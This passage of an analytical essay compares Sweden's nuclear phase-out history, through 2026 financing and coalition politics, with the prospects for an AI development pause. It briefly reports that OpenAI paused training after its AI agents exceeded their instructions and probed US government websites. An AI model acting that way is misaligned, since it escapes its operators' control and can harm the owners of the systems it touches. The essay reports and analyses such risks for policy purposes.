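The most advanced project belongs to Videberg Kraft, a company that plans three small reactors from the British manufacturer Rolls-Royce SMR on the Värö peninsula, near the Ringhals plant. Together they would provide about 1,500 megawatts, compared with about 4,000 for the reactors Sweden has closed.

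In June 2026 the government decided that the state would take a 60 percent stake in Videberg Kraft. According to World Nuclear News' *Swedish state taking majority stake in Videberg Kraft* (2026), the state will pay at most 1.8 billion kronor for the shares and may add up to 34.3 billion in capital during construction, if the other owners contribute their part. It expects to start adding this capital in 2030. Vattenfall's holding will fall from 80 to 20 percent, and Industrikraft, a group of large industrial companies, will keep its 20 percent.

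The state owns Vattenfall, so it already held 80 percent of Videberg Kraft indirectly, and its total share will not change. But most of the cost and risk will now fall on the state budget instead of on Vattenfall.

The state will also support the company in three ways. It will lend the company money at a lower cost than banks would. A two-way contract for difference will fix a price for the company's electricity, with the state making up the gap when the market price is lower and the company paying back the excess when it is higher. The state and the company will also share unexpected losses and profits under a separate arrangement. Industrikraft's chair, Karl-Henrik Sundström, called state ownership "crucial" because new reactors take so long to pay for themselves. By contrast, the predecessors of this group of industrial power users had campaigned to keep reactors that were then profitable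 without such help.

The European Commission must still approve the state aid, and the government expects a decision in late 2027. The shares should be transferred in the second half of that year. Videberg Kraft aims to have its first reactor running in the mid-2030s, about 25 years after the Riksdag lifted the ban.

### The Centre Party changes sides

The election of 13 September 2026 could have interrupted these plans. The Social Democrats, the Left Party, the Greens and the Centre Party won 176 seats, against 173 for the parties behind Kristersson's government. The Centre Party had promised during the campaign to support a government led by the Social Democrats, but more than two months of talks failed. Cole (2026) reported in *Sweden set for new right-wing government as left fumbles grip on power* that the Centre Party's leader, Elisabeth Thand Ringqvist, had rejected both a government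 with Left Party ministers and one that depended on the Sweden Democrats. With the seats divided this way, it was hard to form a government that met both conditions.

On 29 November the party agreed to join Kristersson's coalition. The agreement states that "the planned expansion of new nuclear power will continue" (Cunnane 2026, *New Swedish government to maintain nuclear focus*). It also promises better conditions for all fossil-free power and describes offshore wind, a Centre Party priority, as important for meeting the climate targets.

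In ABC News' *Sweden's parliament hands Kristersson a new term* (2026), the political scientist Johannes Lindvall attributes the switch to the Left Party's demands and the Sweden Democrats' decision to stop insisting on seats in the government. Nuclear power does not seem to have been the reason. The Centre Party accepted the expansion as one term of a deal about who would govern. This shows that the issue had become a much lower priority for the party since 1978, when it brought down its own prime minister's government over two reactors.

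Some critics still saw a betrayal. Tovatt (2026), in *Sveket vid högersvängen*, warned that the financing plan could cost taxpayers about 1,000 billion kronor in the worst case, though he did not show how he calculated this. He also argued that the party had always preferred neutrality between technologies to special help for nuclear power. That criticism has some force. The 2010 replacement rule was compatible with neutrality because it let companies build at their own expense, but state loans and a majority stake are much harder to reconcile with that principle.

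The Riksdag approved Kristersson on 30 November with 127 votes in favour, 158 against and 63 abstentions, which was enough because fewer than half the members voted against him. His four parties have 136 seats, so nine of their members did not vote for him.

In his government statement on 4 December, Kristersson said the government would pursue its plans to increase nuclear capacity (Xinhua, *Swedish PM unveils new gov't, outlines policy agenda*, 2026). The Centre Party received the environment and climate ministry, but energy went to the Moderate Carl-Oskar Bohlin (Energi, 2026). The same day, Jimmie Åkesson, the leader of the Sweden Democrats, worried that the statement had shifted attention to offshore wind. Bohlin replied that Åkesson could feel confident with him as minister, and that the state's main interest was in power that can run on demand (Elander, *Nya energiministerns rekordsnabba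 vindkraftshån*, 2026). The coalition needs outside votes to pass its laws, and with the 62 Sweden Democrats it has 198 of the 349 seats in parliament in favour of nuclear expansion.

### Paying owners if politics changes again

Kristersson's previous government also sought protection against a future government with other views on nuclear power. Regeringskansliet's *Utredning föreslår ny ersättning för kärnkraft som avvecklas* (2026) reports that on 30 June 2026 an official inquiry proposed a new form of compensation for companies whose reactors close because of political decisions. The inquiry delivered its final report on 3 December, and Regeringskansliet's *Utredning föreslår statlig ersättning om kärnkraftsreaktorer avvecklas på grund av politiska beslut* (2026) again describes a proposal for state compensation. The Riksdag has not yet made the proposal law.

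The idea has a precedent in the 1997 phase-out law, which made the Barsebäck closures so expensive for the state. A similar promise made before construction would reassure investors, who might otherwise demand a higher return to cover the risk of another phase-out. It would also make it expensive for any future majority to close the reactors early.

At Videberg Kraft, however, compensation would cost the state less than it seems. If the state and Vattenfall own 80 percent of the company, the state would pay most of any compensation to itself, and only Industrikraft's fifth would go to private owners. The public would still lose the value of the reactors, with or without a compensation law. The promise of compensation would do more to deter closures at plants with mainly private owners, but none of those is under construction either. A new majority in the Riksdag could also repeal the promise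 with little consequence until companies have invested because of it.

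## Whether the case shows that bans erode, and what it implies for an AI pause

Sweden's restriction on nuclear power weakened and finally disappeared, but its parts had very different fates. Concluding from the case that bans on technology don't last, and that an AI pause would go the same way, overlooks those differences. An AI pause is a temporary halt or limit on developing more capable AI systems, whether by law, by treaty or by the developers' own choice.

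| Part of the restriction | Adopted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No reactors beyond the twelve | 1980 | Lifted in 2010, but Sweden has still not built another |
| All reactors closed by 2010 | 1980 | Abandoned in 1997; ten reactors were running in 2010 and six in 2026 |
| Ban on preparing to build a reactor | 1987 | Repealed in 2006 |
| First two closures, in 1995 and 1996 | 1988 | Abandoned in 1991 |
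| Two closures by government order | 1997 | Carried out at Barsebäck in 1999 and 2005 |

The ban on new reactors lasted thirty years, under governments of both left and right. It applied only to reactors that did not yet exist, so no one lost anything they already had. The deadline for closing existing reactors would have removed plants that supplied about half of Sweden's electricity, and no government came close to enforcing it. The state could close working reactors when it was willing to pay, but it did so only twice.

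### Weak demand as a rival explanation

The ban's thirty years are weaker evidence that bans last if nobody wanted to build reactors anyway. In the early 1970s Swedish electricity demand was growing by 7 percent a year, according to the World Nuclear Association, fast enough to double in about ten years. Planning for 24 reactors made sense on the assumption that this growth would continue. The historian Kirchhof, who edited the volume containing Kaijser's study, writes that Sweden lowered its forecasts in the mid-1970s, well before the referendum. By then reactor orders were also declining.

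Events after 2010 support this explanation. Companies could legally replace old reactors, but for sixteen years none started to build one. The historian of technology Per Högselius has written about nuclear power as a technology that rarely lived up to its great promise.

Finland is the best evidence on the other side. In February 2009, as Bergenäs notes, it was building its fifth reactor, then the largest in the world, and it announced plans for a sixth on the day the Swedish government announced its reversal. Finland shares an electricity market with Sweden, so a Swedish company might also have ordered a reactor in the 2000s if the law had allowed it. (It might have regretted the order, since the Finnish reactor did not enter regular service until 2023.)

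Weak demand therefore probably explains most of the lack of new reactor construction. This makes the ban a poor test of whether restrictions survive pressure, because it faced very little for most of the time it was in force.

### Four other countries

Four other European democracies also decided against nuclear power:

| Country | Decision | What already existed | What happened next | Status in 2026 |
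|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 1978 referendum, 50.5% against opening the first plant; parliament then banned nuclear power | One finished plant, never started | Plans to lift the ban ended after Chernobyl | No nuclear power; ban in force |
| Denmark | 1985 decision in parliament to exclude it from energy planning | Research reactors only | No commercial plants | No nuclear power; the government began studying small reactors in 2025 |
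| Italy | 1987 referendum against the nuclear programme | Two plants that then closed and one nearly finished | Government planned ten reactors in 2008; over 90% voted against in 2011 | No nuclear power; the government has proposed a law to allow it again |
| Germany | 1998 coalition decision to phase it out within 20 years | A large working fleet | Weakened in 2010, restored in 2011 | No nuclear power since April 2023 |

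None of the four produces nuclear power today, so Sweden is the exception in this group. Restrictions also seem to last longer where little has been built. Austria and Denmark had no commercial plants in operation and have gone without them for more than forty years, while Sweden kept the six reactors it had running and the six more on the way.

Germany does not fit this pattern. The 2010 extension was worth about €73 billion in extra profits to its energy companies, according to *Efficacy of AI activism*, a study of whether protests can restrain a technology. Vattenfall, the Swedish state's own power company, later sought €4.7 billion in compensation from Germany. The phase-out went ahead anyway. Unlike Sweden's phase-out, Germany's 2011 law gave each reactor its own closing date, so the government could not leave all the closures to the end. Germany also had a Green party that grew out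 of the anti-nuclear movement and never dropped the issue, as Sweden's Centre Party eventually did. But without the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the extension might well have survived.

How many phase-outs have eroded also depends on when one counts. In 2009 Bergenäs listed four countries besides Sweden that had adopted a national phase-out (Belgium, Germany, Italy and Spain) and found that all four had reversed the policy or at least partly backtracked. It was reasonable then to conclude that phase-outs always erode. Two years later, however, Germany restored its phase-out and Italians voted down new reactors. The count could change again, since Italy is trying to return to nuclear power and Belgium delayed its phase-out after Russia invaded Ukraine.

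These cases are too few to estimate the rate at which bans decay, and they are not independent. Kirchhof writes that the Austrian vote inspired the Swedish one, and that protests in the West German village of Wyhl had drawn attention to nuclear power in other countries. Chernobyl and Fukushima each changed policy in more than one country. Kirchhof also chose countries that had decided to phase out or reject nuclear power, and left out those, such as France and Britain, that were investing in new plants. The pattern about existing plants may also be misleading. Austria had plenty of hydropower, and Denmark had a strong anti-nuclear movement with good access to politicians. Those conditions could explain both why the countries built so little and why their bans lasted.

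### Erosion and justified revision

Some restrictions are meant to end. If a government halts a technology until its developers show that it is safe, lifting the halt once they have done so is a success. One can distinguish this from erosion by asking whether the people who ended the restriction dealt with the reasons for adopting it.

Sweden was partly justified in giving up the closure deadline. The deadline rested on an estimate of reactor lifetimes that proved much too short, and voters for Lines 1 and 2 had accepted that the phase-out might go slowly. Bergenäs reports that Prime Minister Reinfeldt did not feel committed to the referendum because it gave no guidance on how to replace the electricity. His reason is only partly fair, because the Line 2 ballot did include measures to reduce the need for nuclear power, such as limits on electric heating. The replacement was missing partly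 because governments had not carried out these measures, and to that extent the deadline eroded.

It is harder to argue that the ban on new reactors was meant to end, since the ballots ruled out expansion without saying when it might resume. Climate change had given the Riksdag a new reason to want nuclear power, and voters had changed their minds about the phase-out. But the 2010 bill did not discuss the spread of plutonium, one of the original objections, and two of the government's own members complained about the omission. A new majority is entitled to weigh the risks and benefits differently, but anyone who had counted on the ban would still have seen it end without an answer to one of their main worries.

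### What historians of restraint can show

Several writers on AI have used the history of technology to argue that restraint is more common than people think. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas collects technologies that governments and companies delayed or abandoned, including radiological weapons, an early Soviet version of the internet, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began. He thinks people undercount such cases because failures of arms control are more memorable than technologies that nobody built. Katja Grace, in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), includes nuclear energy, human cloning and geoengineering among the valuable technologies that concerns about safety or ethics seem to have slowed drastically.

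The weakness of such lists is that it's hard to know why a technology stalled. Maas suggests that electric cars declined in the early twentieth-century United States partly because petrol cars seemed more masculine, but poor batteries explain the decline at least as well. Sweden poses the same problem for Grace's example, because low demand accounts for much of the ban's apparent effect.

Maas concedes that motives are hard to untangle but warns against the opposite mistake of assuming that an abandoned technology was never viable. The warning applies to Sweden too, because the reactor market did not collapse for purely commercial reasons. In the United States, according to *Efficacy of AI activism*, strict regulation has effectively blocked new plants. The weak market, which seems to be an alternative explanation to restraint, may therefore have resulted partly from restraint in other countries.

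Miles Brundage, commenting on Grace's essay, objected that it used "slowing down AI" to cover very different measures, such as cutting investment in computing power and moving researchers to safety work. The Swedish record supports his objection, since the ban on new reactors and the deadline for closing old ones had different outcomes.

The closest existing comparison between a nuclear phase-out and AI seems to be *Efficacy of AI activism*, which estimates that protests raised the probability of Germany's phase-out by 10 to 30 percentage points. Its Swedish case is the nuclear weapons programme abandoned in the 1960s, not the 1980 referendum. The estimates are rough at best, because they rest on a few hours' research per case and the study wrongly says that Italy never introduced nuclear power. In the comments, a reader objected that none of the technologies was backed by companies willing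 to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying. The reply cited the profits at stake in Germany. The German case shows that a government can overrule an industry with a lot to lose, but German reactors were not the most promising new technology in the world economy.

### From reactors to AI models

A pause that stops companies from training more capable models, but leaves existing ones in use, resembles the ban on new reactors more than the closure deadline. People and businesses would keep the tools they already depend on. This is an advantage, because the Swedish unions and paper mills fought hardest to keep electricity they were already using. But most Swedish companies had lost interest in new reactors, while AI companies and their investors badly want the next model. Maas observes that restraint has been easier when a technology's development was long and uncertain, with no profitable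 uses along the way. AI companies can sell each new model while they work on the next, so a pause would face strong pressure from the start.

An AI pause might not need to last nearly as long as Sweden's phase-out policy did. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith doubts that a halt could hold for several decades, because governments change, many actors could develop AI, and research is hard to monitor. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, but writes in a personal capacity.) He thinks a pause of a few years could still be very valuable. About 0.75 percent of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1 percent. Assuming that safe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, would remove both risks, he roughly calculates that another year of delay is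 worthwhile if it lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He expects safety research to achieve that reduction for some years, though maybe not for decades.

Grace criticises the habit of treating any delay that can't last forever as worthless. Even Sweden's failed deadline lasted a long time, remaining official policy for 17 years. However, the Swedish case may somewhat overstate how long an AI pause would last, because AI improves so quickly that pressure to end a pause could build within months.

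Foreign competition is a much bigger problem for an AI pause than it was for Sweden's nuclear phase-out. Swedish industry worried about cheaper power in Norway and France, but a reactor in France did not make Sweden less secure. In September 2026, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China and meant to stay ahead (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). That same week, he had agreed with President Xi to share information on AI dangers.

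Carlsmith argues that such a race need not be hopeless. In his example, the risk of human extinction is 50 percent if a country builds superintelligence first and 60 percent if its rival does, so the country has reason to race if its rival is racing. If both go slowly, the risk falls to 10 percent, and a country that breaks away raises the danger to itself by 40 points. Each side therefore has good reason to hold back as long as the other does. The numbers are illustrative, and the argument fails if a leader doesn't believe in the danger. Sweden could keep its ban whatever other countries did, but an AI pause might collapse because of a decision made abroad.

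Violations of an AI pause would also be harder to detect. Nobody can secretly build a large power reactor in Sweden, and an owner needs a licence to run one. The nearest equivalent to a reactor in AI is computing power. Training the most advanced models takes huge numbers of chips from a very specific supply chain, which Carlsmith considers an important source of leverage. Better algorithms are much harder to control because researchers can develop them without a large, visible facility.

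The case also bears on whether an AI pause should cover research. Sweden's "thought ban" on preparing to build reactors seems to have discouraged safety work while adding little to the ban on building them. The same mistake would do more harm with AI, because in Carlsmith's view the main purpose of a pause is to give safety researchers time, and they need to work on actual AI systems. But an exemption for safety research would be hard to police, since the same experiments can make models more capable.

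The biggest physical difference between a nuclear ban and an AI pause is how quickly work can restart. Sweden lifted its ban in 2010 and hopes to have a new reactor in the mid-2030s, which gives a later government plenty of time to change course. An AI company that still has its chips and staff can resume training almost at once. In September 2026, OpenAI paused for the second time in three months while it reviewed incidents in which its AI agents had exceeded their instructions on government websites. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, training and evaluation of its most capable models resumed on 1 October, after less than two weeks.

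### Dates, conditions and who decides

Sweden tried both dates and conditions, and each had a weakness. A date thirty years away let every government leave the work to a later one. In 1991 the Riksdag kept the 2010 deadline but replaced the dates for the first two closures with conditions so loose that two parties could tell their voters opposite things about when closures would begin. A condition for ending an AI pause would have to be much more precise, and someone would have to judge whether developers had met it.

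In 2026 the companies mostly judged this for themselves. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", Condon reported. Two days after that report, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. The company hopes these documents will eventually become full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in other safety-critical industries. Carlsmith would have a neutral third party certify that a developer had met the standard, which would make the condition harder to loosen quietly. He also warns against demanding formal proof of safety, because delay has its own downsides.

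Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This also suggests that a single company can pause only briefly before its rivals catch up. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies. Siddiqui thought agreement might be difficult.

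Proposals for binding rules vary in how much they would stop. Carlsmith describes a 2025 proposal by Scher and colleagues for a treaty that would include the United States and China and halt further progress. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Instead, he outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators embedded in the companies. It would also slow development at the frontier and set speed limits to keep AI systems from taking over the work of improving themselves.

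A law of this kind could erode as Sweden's did, but legislators would have to weaken it in public, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic can end their pauses without anyone else's approval. Ending the Swedish ban took a bill, a public debate and a very close vote, three months before an election.
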